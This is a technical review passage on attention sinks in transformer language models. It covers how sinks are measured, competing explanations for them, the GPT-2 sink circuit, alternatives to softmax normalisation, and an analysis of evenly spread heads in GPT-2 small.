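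They took the line-break result as evidence that position matters more than meaning, but line breaks aren't a neutral replacement. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists them, along with full stops, commas and words such as "the" and "of", among the tokens that become sinks elsewhere in a text.

### Measuring a sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the usual measure. For each head, they average the first column of the attention matrix over all T rows, then count the heads whose average exceeds a threshold ε:

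α = (1/T) Σ_i A_i1

sink rate = share of heads with α > ε

The researchers found no principled way to choose ε. They settled on 0.3 because it was strict and gave results that changed little with text length, and they fixed T at 64 for fair comparisons. On ordinary text, the sink rate was 0.925 in LLaMA2-7B and 0.990 in LLaMA3-8B. On random tokens, it was still 0.901 and 0.912, respectively. These results show more convincingly than the line breaks that a sink doesn't depend on meaning.

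Text length affects whether a head counts as having a sink, because early rows have fewer tokens to attend to and so an even share is larger. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average weight of 0.074 over 64 rows but 0.211 over 16, so a threshold of 0.2 would count it as having a sink in the shorter text. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, saw this effect when they gave Llama-2-7B 16 copies of a single token. The sink rate was 0.959 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.0001 at 0.3.

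With natural text and no BOS token, their results for the first position depend on the threshold to very different degrees:

| Model | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.868 | 0.817 | 0.611 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.226 | 0.034 | 0.0001 |

Llama-2-7B has strong sinks in most heads at any of these thresholds. In Mistral-7B, either nearly a quarter of heads have a sink or practically none do, depending on the threshold. A single sink rate also doesn't show whether the heads above the threshold average 0.31 or 0.95.

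The choice of rows to include can matter less. For a model trained with a mask that forces a sink, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) gives a rate of 0.927 over all rows and 0.950 excluding the first sixteen.

Some researchers use column totals instead. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token whose column total exceeds τ times the average, and gives 1,000 as an example of τ. Since every row sums to 1, the average column total is also 1. A column can't total more than the number of rows, so with τ at 1,000, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could qualify as a sink.

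### Why a sink exists at all

Xiao and colleagues attribute the sink to row normalisation, which they say leads the model to learn to put the weight that a query doesn't need on particular tokens. Gu and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training models of about 60 million parameters with an extra key in every head that every query could attend to. They call this key a key bias, but unlike the bias b_K discussed earlier, it adds a column to the attention matrix and doesn't cancel.

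| What each head has in addition | Sink rate on the extra key | Sink rate on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.182 | 3.73 |
| A learned key with a value of zero | 0.733 | 0.000 | 3.72 |
| A learned key with a fixed value vector of length 20 | 0.015 | 0.259 | 3.71 |
| A learned value vector added to the output, no key | – | 0.175 | 3.73 |

When the extra key had a value of zero, the sink moved to it and the model predicted just as well, so these models didn't need the first token's content. The sink returned to the first token when the extra key had a long value vector, so the spare weight has to go where it adds little to the output. Models trained without the sum-to-one rule can avoid sinks altogether, as a later section describes, which also supports an explanation based on normalisation.

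Another explanation is that a head attends to the first token when it has nothing to add, because that token's short value vector keeps the head's output small. BERT's heads seem to use separators in the same way. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B, which attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest. Gu and colleagues likewise found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B were much shorter than the average for other tokens.

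This complements the explanation from row normalisation. But the sink may still be necessary even if its output is small under normal conditions. When Xiao and colleagues removed a column and let the remaining weights grow, some models failed badly. A later test, covered in the section on describing every head in a model, moves the sink's weight to recent tokens instead.

Barbero and colleagues also examine what a model gains from heads that write so little. Over many layers and long texts, mixing between tokens can make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart, and attention to the first token slows this mixing.

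Their argument bounds how strongly a change in one token can affect another token's final vector. The bound adds up all routes between the two tokens through the layers, and each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Suppose a model has one head per layer, and every row gives 0.8 to the first token. The other tokens share 0.2, so, ignoring the residual connection, the two-step routes through them have a combined weight of at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The first token can't pass the change on either, because under a causal mask its vector doesn't depend on later tokens.

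Barbero and colleagues tested whether attention to the first token limits how much tokens affect one another. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It affected the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). Removing BOS may also disturb a model that relies on it in other ways, so the extra spread isn't necessarily all due to losing this limit.

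The mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report both patterns, using the Llama 3.1 family and models they trained themselves. In an earlier comparison of five model families, Gu and colleagues found that sinks became more obvious with size only in Pythia. There is good evidence that sinks reduce mixing, but less evidence that models develop them for this reason. An extra key with a value of zero would also reduce mixing, so Gu and colleagues' experiment fits all three explanations.

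### Massive activations and the circuit in GPT-2

The residual vector at a sink token usually has a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest and nearly the same on every text. Researchers call them massive activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), they appear after the feed-forward network of the second layer and last until the final one. (The feed-forward network, or MLP, is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.)

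Most models normalise the residual vector before attention, dividing it by its overall size. If a few coordinates are enormous, the others shrink to almost nothing, and the result points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is. The token therefore has nearly the same key in every text. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's key is short, but its angle to the queries is small enough to give it a high score.

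Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the whole process in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. This model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and its queries have a learned bias. The sink arises in four steps:

1. GPT-2 adds the vector for position 1 to the first token's embedding.
2. The first layer's MLP turns this position signal into a vector with three huge coordinates, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
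3. In later layers, the key matrix maps these coordinates to a key that points in a similar direction to the query bias. At other positions, the key from the position signal tends to point away from the bias.
4. The dot product of query bias and key adds the same large amount to the first token's score in every row.

The last step is the column term b_Q · k_j described earlier.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed one part at a time. They used texts of 40 tokens and measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each text to position 1, in layers 4 to 11 of 12. If attention were spread evenly, this average would be about 0.034.

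| Change to the model | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
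| Zero the three matching columns of the key matrix | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns of the key matrix | 0.563 |

The sink requires the processed position signal but barely depends on the first token's identity. The query bias accounts for only part of the sink, since nearly half of the attention weight remains without it. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute and that their circuit explains how GPT-2 produces a sink but not why it does.

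The circuit can't be general either, because many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and others have no position vectors or no MLPs. A method that removes the sink from GPT-2 by changing one of these parts may have no effect on the sink in another model.

### Hidden states before a sink forms

In GPT-2, massive activations appear to cause the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) more generally attributes sinks to these activations rather than to softmax, because in the models it examined, sinks consistently appeared in the layers after the massive activations began.

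Other results suggest that sinks do not require massive activations. Gu and colleagues' models with an extra key had sinks but no massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the training signal through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot that changed how a model combines the outputs of its layers. The largest activation fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while attention to sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202.

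Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, looked at the order of events within a single pass through the model. They define a sink as having formed at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3, leaving out the first 16 rows. In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of the 50 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40. The abrupt jump in activation size came at layer 6 for all 50, so it can't have caused the sinks that formed at layer 3, although it may have contributed to the later ones.

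Their main finding is that the singular values of the hidden states, which describe how the variation between a text's tokens is spread over different directions, help predict whether a sink will form in the next layer. Depth alone predicts sinks quite well, so they compared prompts at the same layer of the same model. Predictions from the current attention pattern alone had an average precision of 0.857, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and adding the singular values raised this to 0.913. In the strictest comparison, the improvement was clearest two to three layers before the sink. It varied between sets of prompts, and on 372 new prompts for Qwen3 it was no longer clearly different from zero.

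Yang and Song also changed the singular values after a layer had computed its attention, so the change could affect only later layers. Edits in a direction learned from other prompts affected later sinks more than nearly all random edits of the same size. The effects were small, and the sinks became stronger in some cases and weaker in others. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, moving the hidden states towards those typical just before a sink weakened later sinks. In GPT-OSS, moving them towards the states of prompts with strong later sinks strengthened later sinks. The state of all the tokens together therefore influences whether a sink forms. This doesn't explain why models have sinks, and the study covers only sinks at the first position.

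### Why the sink lands on the first token

Any token with a suitable key and a short value vector could act as a sink for the spare attention weight, whatever its position. Xiao and colleagues proposed that the first tokens have an advantage in training because nearly all later positions can attend to them. The mixing explanation suggests another advantage, since the first token's vector contains no information from the rest of the text.

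The causal mask seems to matter. BERT has no causal mask, and its strongest bands are often on the separator tokens. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in the image generator SD3, which doesn't process tokens in a fixed left-to-right order, the main sink was at the first position less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

But visibility alone doesn't explain the sink. Gu and colleagues trained models in which each position could attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The first token was visible to no more positions than most other tokens, yet the sink still formed there if the window was large enough. In later rows, the earliest token still in the window typically didn't become a sink.

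Kiya and colleagues tested three other things that distinguish the first position. It usually holds BOS, it has the first position encoding, and under a causal mask it can attend only to itself. When they moved BOS to position 16, a sink appeared there, but the two Llama models also kept a strong sink at position 1. In Mistral-7B, the sink rate at position 1 fell from 0.983 to 0.168, so the sink in this model depends mainly on BOS. Changing the position encoding of the first token's key had little effect. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the rate went from 0.931 to 0.927.

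They then removed BOS and, in texts of 64 tokens, forced position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, as position 1 always does.

| Model | Position 16 before, ε = 0.3 | Position 16 after, ε = 0.3 | Position 16 after, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0073 | 0.8397 | 0.0095 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0012 | 0.7424 | 0.0120 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0000 | 0.5085 | 0.0182 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0000 | 0.4703 | 0.0054 |
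| Mistral-7B | 0.0373 | 0.1509 | 0.0304 |

At the usual threshold, a sink appeared at position 16 in most of Llama-2-7B's heads. The forced weight of 1 in row 16 can't explain this, because that row is only one of the 49 in the average. The figure for position 17 remained close to zero.

At a threshold of 0.5, the new sink almost disappears. This is partly because of row normalisation. Position 1 kept its own sink, and each row's attention sums to 1, so from row 16 onwards the two positions can't both average more than 0.5. The new sink's strength also depended on the text. For Llama-2-7B at the 0.3 threshold, its rate was 0.8397 on Wikipedia articles but 0.5561 on maths problems.

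Heavy attention to the first token depends mostly on the early layers. In Llama-2-7B, forcing self-attention in layers 1 to 3 alone gave a rate of 0.7724, but doing so in three middle or three late layers had no effect. Kiya and colleagues proposed that the early layers respond to a position whose attention output contains only its own value vector.

One experiment tested this without changing the attention weights, by using texts made of one repeated token. All the value vectors are then the same, so averaging them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position developed massive activations, and no single token became a sink. Putting a different token in second place left only position 1 unmixed, and the first-token sink returned.

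When the different token came third, positions 1 and 2 were both unmixed. In Llama-2-7B, the sink rate at position 1 was 0.683 at a threshold of 0.3 but only 0.084 at 0.5, consistent with the two tokens sharing the attention weight. The effect was weaker in Mistral-7B and almost absent in Pythia-1B.

This explains how some trained models recognise the first position, but not all. When Ran-Milo and colleagues gave GPT-2's first token the position vector of the second, its sink nearly vanished, even though the token could still attend only to itself. GPT-2 relies on the position vector instead. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that repeated tokens eliminated the sink in the LLaMA models but left a sink rate of 0.623 in GPT2-XL.

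Training can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sample with random ones, the second token had a sink rate of 0.141 and the first only 0.020, even though the first was still the only token that could attend only to itself. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every sample, the sink always formed on that token. The first position is easy for a model to recognise in any text, but a model can learn to use another token if training makes that token reliable.

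## What happens to the patterns when the sum-to-one rule is changed

If row normalisation causes attention sinks, models trained under a different rule should have weaker sinks or none. Researchers have tried many other rules, mostly to make models train better or run faster. Their results also help to show which patterns come from normalisation.

### Other ways to turn scores into weights

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post, proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator, so that a head can give every token a small weight when all the scores are low. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a version in which each head learns the size of the extra term:

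A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

Miller's rule is the case b = 0. If a row has three scores of 0 and b is 2, the denominator is 3 + e² = 10.39, so each token gets a weight of 0.096 and the row sums to 0.289 instead of 1. The other 0.711 goes to no token. The extra term works like the additional key with a value of zero that Gu and colleagues gave their small models, except that its score is the same for every query.

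*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this rule is the same as ordinary softmax with every weight in row i multiplied by

R_i = σ(log Σ_k exp(s_ik) − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

R_i is also the sum of the row. In the example, the row sums to σ(log 3 − 2) = σ(−0.90) = 0.289. The ratios between the tokens' weights are the same as under softmax, but adding a constant to every score now changes the weights. If all three scores rise from 0 to 5, the row sum rises from 0.289 to 0.984.

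Sigmoid attention computes each weight from its own score and leaves out the division:

A_ij = σ(s_ij)

ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero. One version divides by the number of earlier positions, n_i = i − 1 (or 1 in the first row), to keep long rows from growing:

A_ij = max(0, s_ij) / n_i

The table applies these rules to row 3, with the row sum in brackets.

| Rule | Scores 0, 0, 0 | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 2, 1, 3 |
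|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 (1) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 (1) | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 (1) |
| Softmax with b = 2 | 0.096, 0.096, 0.096 (0.289) | 0.399, 0.147, 0.054 (0.601) | 0.197, 0.072, 0.534 (0.803) |
| Sigmoid | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (1.5) | 0.881, 0.731, 0.5 (2.11) | 0.881, 0.731, 0.953 (2.56) |
| ReLU | 0, 0, 0 (0) | 1, 0.5, 0 (1.5) | 1, 0.5, 1.5 (3) |

Between the last two columns, only the third score changes. Under both versions of softmax, the first two weights fall. Under sigmoid and ReLU, they stay the same, because the weights no longer share a fixed total.

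Gated attention keeps softmax and changes what happens afterwards. It multiplies the head's output r_i by a gate that depends on the residual vector x_i at the query position:

r′_i = σ(x_i W_g) ⊙ r_i

The gate can be a single number for the whole head or a separate number for each coordinate, in which case ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Each row of the attention matrix still sums to one, but the gate can now shrink the head's output to nearly zero.

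*Affine-Scaled Attention* rescales the softmax weights and adds a constant:

A_ij = α_i · softmax_ij + (ᾱ − α_i)/N

Here the model computes α_i from the residual vector at the query position, ᾱ is a running average of α over training, and N is the number of keys. Under a causal mask, row i sums to α_i + (i/N)(ᾱ − α_i). In the last row, where i = N, the sum is ᾱ, so by this formula the input can change the sum a good deal in early rows but hardly at all in late ones. The added constant also gives every token in a row the same extra weight, which produces a faint uniform band in the matrix whatever the keys are. If α_i is larger than ᾱ, the constant is negative, and some weights can fall below zero.

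*Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (Richter and Wattenhofer, 2020), an older proposal, also allowed negative weights. It subtracted the row's mean from each score, divided by the row's standard deviation, then applied a learned scale and offset. With the initial settings, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The weights in each row still have a fixed sum (zero at the start of training), but the output is no longer confined to the region that the value vectors enclose. Richter and Wattenhofer proved that their weighting can represent the exclusive-or function and that no convex combination can, although a softmax transformer can get round this with several heads and layers. On a synthetic task of picking out one token from 128, models with softmax weights worked over a narrower range of learning rates and sizes than models with the new weighting. The results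 concern how easily models train, and don't show which bands normalisation causes.

### A task that requires a sink

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Yuval Ran-Milo (2026) proved that softmax attention can't do a certain simple task without a sink. Each sequence in the task begins with a BOS token. One later position, chosen at random, holds a trigger token, and the rest hold ordinary tokens. Three coordinates of each input vector mark the token as BOS, trigger or ordinary. The other coordinates hold random content, except in the BOS vector, where they are zero.

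The model must output the zero vector at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of all the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. This task imitates heads like the one in Gemma 7B that reacts to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS.

The main theorem covers a model with one causal attention head and no residual connection or feed-forward network. It assumes at least four tokens, at least two content coordinates, and content drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. A model's error is the error of its worst output across all inputs and positions. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level below which every such model gives BOS a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ.

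The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. Position 1 can attend only to itself and has to output zero, so the value vector of BOS must be close to zero.
2. Suppose some other non-trigger position keeps a fixed share of its weight on ordinary tokens. Its output must still be close to zero. The tokens' contributions might cancel each other in one sequence, but the same tokens also occur in shorter sequences, where softmax can't give them less weight. Comparing these cases shows that each contribution has to be close to zero by itself.
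3. Since the weights aren't small, the value vectors must be. The model therefore maps a whole range of different ordinary tokens to almost nothing.
4. Take two tokens from this range that differ in one content coordinate, and put each of them between BOS and the same trigger. The correct averages differ by half the difference between the tokens. But only the trigger's value vector now contributes noticeably to the output, so both outputs lie along the same line. With at least two content coordinates to choose from, the differing one can be picked so that no change along this line matches the difference in the averages.

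The contradiction does not apply to BOS because the average excludes BOS. The model can map BOS to zero without losing anything it needs at the trigger.

For models with several attention layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. A third theorem gives a ReLU attention model that does the task perfectly and puts no weight on BOS at non-trigger positions. Its scores are positive at the trigger and zero everywhere else, so every other row contains only zeros.

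Ran-Milo then trained softmax and ReLU attention models on sequences of 16 tokens until the largest error in a batch was below 0.01. Across 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, the single-head softmax model gave BOS a weight close to 1 at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation. The same model with ReLU attention reached similar accuracy with weights on BOS close to zero. Larger models had residual connections and several heads. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no weight, while other heads had clear sinks. No head in the ReLU versions had a sink.

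The argument also works for any rule that keeps every row sum above a fixed positive number and never raises a token's weight when another token is added to the row. Sigmoid weights divided by their row sum meet both conditions. Plain ReLU weights don't, because a row of them can sum to zero.

Some heads in language models seem to work like this. Besides the Gemma head, Ran-Milo points to a Llama 2-7B head, described by other researchers, that has varied patterns on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. Still, real heads have more freedom than the theorem allows. A head could output the same non-zero vector whenever it has nothing to add, and a later layer could subtract it. Two heads could also cancel each other's output, and small errors may not matter. The proof shows that a sink can be necessary, but a language model may have many sinks it doesn't need. The proof also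 does little to explain why the sink is usually the first token, since in this task BOS is the only token whose content never matters.

### Concentration without a need for it

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) offer a different explanation in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*. They argue that training pushes softmax weights towards a single token even when spreading them out would work just as well.

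They study a stripped-down model with one row of trainable scores a_i and a trainable value vector for each token. Write s_i for the softmax weights and u_i for how strongly value i moves the output towards the right answer. Under gradient descent with very small steps, leaving out common factors, these change as follows:

da_i/dt ∝ s_i (u_i − Σ_k s_k u_k)

du_i/dt ∝ s_i

A token's score rises if its value is more useful than the weighted average and falls if less useful. Tokens with more weight also get larger updates to their values, so an early lead grows. For a two-class problem with logistic loss, Varre and colleagues prove that a row that starts uniform ends with all its weight on one token. When the model has to match a fixed vector under squared error, the gradient shrinks sooner and the weights concentrate only partly.

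The subtraction of the average comes from row normalisation. Sigmoid and ReLU weights have no such term, and in simulations they didn't concentrate in this way. The proof assumes that the gradient always points in the same direction and that scores and values can change freely, whereas a transformer computes them from the tokens.

Varre and colleagues ran an experiment in which every token in a text came from a set that belonged to a single class. Any one token identified the class, so any attention pattern could solve the task. Even so, changing one token could easily reverse the prediction of a softmax model with one layer and one head. The effect faded as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

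Ran-Milo's theorem concerns tasks that can't be done without a sink, while this account explains how a sink might form without being needed. Both predict that sinks should weaken when normalisation is removed, so retraining a model without it can't show which explanation is right.

### Sinks in models trained with sigmoid attention

Gu and colleagues also trained their 60-million-parameter models with different attention rules. At the usual threshold of 0.3, the sink rate was 18.18 per cent with softmax and 0.44 per cent with sigmoid attention. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their row sum raised the rate to 30.24 per cent. This is good evidence that sinks depend on the normalisation rather than the exponential function. Sigmoid models without normalisation still had no sinks at 1 billion parameters.

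The difference between 18.18 and 30.24 per cent probably doesn't show that normalised sigmoid attention is more prone to sinks than softmax. Changing only the weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, moved the sink rate for softmax models between 15.20 and 41.08 per cent with little change in loss. Much stronger weight decay removed the sinks, but those models predicted text far worse, with a loss of 5.24 compared with 3.73.

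Varre and colleagues tested more rules on two-layer transformers. The models had to continue a repeated pair of tokens in otherwise random text. They can do this with heads that match the current token to an earlier copy, but the random stretches contain no copy to match. Varre and colleagues counted a head as a sink head if it put more than 90 per cent of its total weight on the first token in those stretches.

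With softmax, the second layer had a clear vertical band at the first token. The band did not appear with sigmoid attention or linear attention, which uses the raw score as the weight, when the weights were not normalised. Across six ways of computing weights, those that gave positive, normalised weights consistently produced more sink heads than the others. Normalisation had less effect when weights could be negative, presumably because contributions can then cancel, which gives a head another way to output very little.

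Varre and colleagues also compared two published 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention. Other researchers had trained both with matched settings and computing budgets. For each head, Varre and colleagues measured the average share of total weight on the highest-scoring token. These shares were clearly larger in the softmax model. The highest-scoring token can be any token, so this isn't a direct count of first-token sinks.

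Removing normalisation can make a model perform worse. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) compared 1-billion-parameter models on a set of standard language tests. With one way of encoding positions, sigmoid attention averaged 49.5 and softmax 49.4. With rotary encoding, sigmoid averaged 48.3 and softmax 50.6, and sigmoid fell to 46.0 without a bias added to its attention scores.

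### Gates, extra terms and rescaled weights

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested gates at a much larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They compared over 30 variants, using models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any token, and models with 1.7 billion parameters. The best variant put a separate gate on each head's output.

| | Ordinary softmax | With gate |
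|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token, average over layers | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention to the first token, layer 21 | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity of the 15-billion-parameter model after 400 billion tokens | 6.026 | 5.761 |

The attention rows in the gated model still sum to one, so the sum-to-one rule alone can't produce the sink. The sink seems to depend on whether a head has another way to produce a small output. With a gate, the head can attend to any tokens and then shrink the result. The weight that used to go to the first token has to go to other tokens, but that doesn't mean those tokens have become more important. In the final layer, the gate strengthened the existing tendency to attend to individual tokens.

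*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* found a much weaker effect in models of about 1 million parameters. Average attention to the first token was 0.316 without a gate and 0.261 with one. Three training runs of the ungated model had given 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405, so the paper calls the comparison inconclusive. After only 1,500 training steps, the gates were mostly open and probably did little to switch heads off. Their average value was 0.686, compared with the 0.116 that the paper quotes from Qiu and colleagues.

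The same study changed the training objective without changing the architecture. Models trained to predict at every position gave the first token 0.316 of their attention, and models trained only to answer a question at the end gave it 0.049. Both used ordinary softmax, so normalisation doesn't produce a strong sink in every case. This fits the idea that a sink forms when many positions have to produce an output but have little to attend to. However, both versions answered only about a third of the questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing among the answers in the text.

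*Affine-Scaled Attention* compared its rule with ordinary softmax and with the learned denominator term used in gpt-oss. It trained models of three sizes on 20 billion tokens, using larger models as teachers. It measured perplexity on C4, a set of web text, and averaged accuracy over six common-sense tests.

| Model size | Measure | Softmax | Learned extra term | Affine-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
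| 0.5 billion | Perplexity | 71.7 | 81.5 | 70.6 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| 1 billion | Perplexity | 61.9 | 68.3 | 58.9 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 56.7 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| 3 billion | Perplexity | 44.9 | 48.5 | 40.8 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 60.8 | 61.6 | 62.4 |

In the 1-billion-parameter models, the learned extra term reduced attention to the first token, but much of it remained. Affine scaling reduced it further. GPT-OSS also has the extra term, and Yang and Song's work on it, described earlier, still involved prompts with strong first-token sinks.

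*Affine-Scaled Attention* attributes the remaining concentration to an extra term that doesn't depend on the input. This may be part of the explanation, since Gu and colleagues completely removed the first-token sink in their small models by adding a key whose score does depend on the query. But the row sum can still vary when b is fixed, because a query can lower it by scoring low against every key.

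### Changing softmax in a finished model

Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, replaced softmax with approximations in ten trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, without retraining them. They wanted to speed up attention on current graphics processors, where computing exponentials can be a bottleneck.

This tests how much precision an existing model needs. The model's queries, keys and values developed under softmax, so a new rule may cause damage that wouldn't occur in a model trained with that rule. The patterns that remain also don't show which ones would have formed under a different rule. All of Zhu and colleagues' versions keep the row sum at one, so they don't test what happens when a head's total weight can fall below one.

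In their tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, keeping only the largest half of the weights in every row raised perplexity by 0.131 per cent, keeping the largest quarter raised it by 0.828 per cent, and keeping about 1 per cent raised it by 90 per cent. Much of the faint part of a row in a softmax heatmap therefore has little effect on this model's predictions.

The differences among the larger weights matter more. Zhu and colleagues gave equal weights to the tokens with above-average scores, one layer at a time. Predictions were worse than with softmax weights on the same tokens, whichever of the 28 layers was changed. A band that looks roughly even may therefore contain differences that the model uses.

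They also rounded the scores to a fixed number of levels. Placing the levels closer together near the highest score increased the typical error in the logarithm of a weight by 27.9 per cent but reduced the harm to predictions by 71.7 per cent. The tiny weights that stand out on a log-scale heatmap therefore matter much less here than the large ones.

The size of a change in the pattern doesn't fully determine its effect, either. Zhu and colleagues flattened or sharpened the rows, adjusting both changes so that the weights moved by the same average distance on a standard measure. At the smaller of two distances, flattening did more harm than sharpening in seven of ten models and less in two, with no clear difference in the other.

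### Reading rows that don't sum to one

When row sums vary, a small sum can show that a head found little to attend to, which an ordinary softmax row can't. With a learned extra term, the sum depends on how high the scores in the row are relative to b. Since b is the same in every row of a head, the sums can be compared between rows. Anyone who knows b can even recover the scores themselves from the weights, not just their differences:

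s_ij = b + log A_ij − log(1 − R_i)

In the earlier example, A_ij is 0.096 and R_i is 0.289, which gives a score of 0.

A weight also stops being a share of the total. The weight of 0.096 in that example is a third of its row's total, while the same weight in an ordinary softmax row is less than a tenth. Dividing each weight by its row sum gives the shares but hides how much the head attended overall, so it's best to report the row sum as well. The weights also need to be divided by their row sum before calculating entropy. If a rule allows negative weights, the results of this division can't be read as shares.

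Sink rates can mislead for the same reason. A sigmoid weight is 0.5 when the score is 0, so a head whose scores are all 0 would pass a threshold of 0.3 at every token, even though each token's share of the total weight in row 100 would be 0.01.

Some of the cancellations described at the start of the report no longer hold. A key bias has no effect under softmax, but it generally does under the other rules. The value bias is now multiplied by the row sum, so its effect on the output varies from one position to the next.

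In gated models, the attention matrix still looks like an ordinary softmax matrix, but it doesn't show the effect of the gate. If a head has a single gate value of 0.05 at some position, a weight of 0.8 in that row contributes only 0.04 times the value vector. If each coordinate has its own gate, no single number can correct the weight, so value-weighted attention has to apply the gate to the value vector before measuring its length.

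## Evenly spread attention heads in GPT-2 small

Some attention heads give small weights to many earlier tokens. On a heatmap, such a head looks faint, with no cell standing out, but the combined contributions from those tokens can still carry information about the text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out what six of these heads collect in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

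Row normalisation is the main obstacle, because it makes each weight depend on every token in its row. Gibson argues that some heads average over so many tokens that the softmax denominator, after an adjustment for position, changes little from one text to another. We can then treat the denominator as a constant, so the head's output becomes a sum with one term per token.

### Splitting each score into position and content

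In the first layer, attention hasn't mixed the tokens yet. The residual vector at position j is just the token's embedding, E(t_j), plus GPT-2's position vector, P_j. If the key were a linear function of this sum, the score would split into a part u_ij that depends on the key's position and a part v_i(t_j) that depends on its token. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product:

exp(s_ij) = exp(u_ij) · exp(v_i(t_j))

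The query depends only on the token and position of row i. Once these are fixed, anyone with the model's weights can compute both factors without running the model on a text.

The split isn't exact, because the normalisation before attention divides E(t_j) + P_j by its length, which depends on the token and the position together. Gibson therefore approximates the key as

k_j ≈ √768 · (E(t_j) + P_i) W_K / |E(t_j) + P_i| + √768 · (P_j − P_i) W_K / √(|P_j|² + C²)

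Here 768 is the number of entries in the residual vector, W_K is the head's key matrix, and C is the midpoint between the shortest and longest token vectors. Within row i, the first term depends only on the token and the second only on the position. When j = i, the second term is zero and the formula is exact.

The approximation relies on two features of GPT-2. Token vectors and position vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.15, so the squared length of their sum is close to the sum of their squared lengths. Position vectors also vary little in length after the first 100 positions, as Gibson reported in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (2025). Moving a token to a nearby position therefore hardly changes the length of the sum.

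Changing the token changes the divisor by up to about 20 per cent either way, and the second term does not account for this. The formula therefore subtracts P_i in the second term, which keeps that term small for keys near the query. Most first-layer heads put most of their weight on those keys, so an error in the divisor has little effect.

To check the result, Gibson compared true and approximate attention rows on 100 web texts using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. The distance was typically about 0.05 for the six heads in the study, so the approximation puts around 5 per cent of a row's weight in the wrong places. This figure covers only the error from splitting the keys. The later steps, which replace the denominators with constants, add further errors.

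### Three kinds of positional kernel

Applying softmax to the positional parts alone gives the positional kernel:

pos_ij = exp(u_ij) / Σ_k exp(u_ik)

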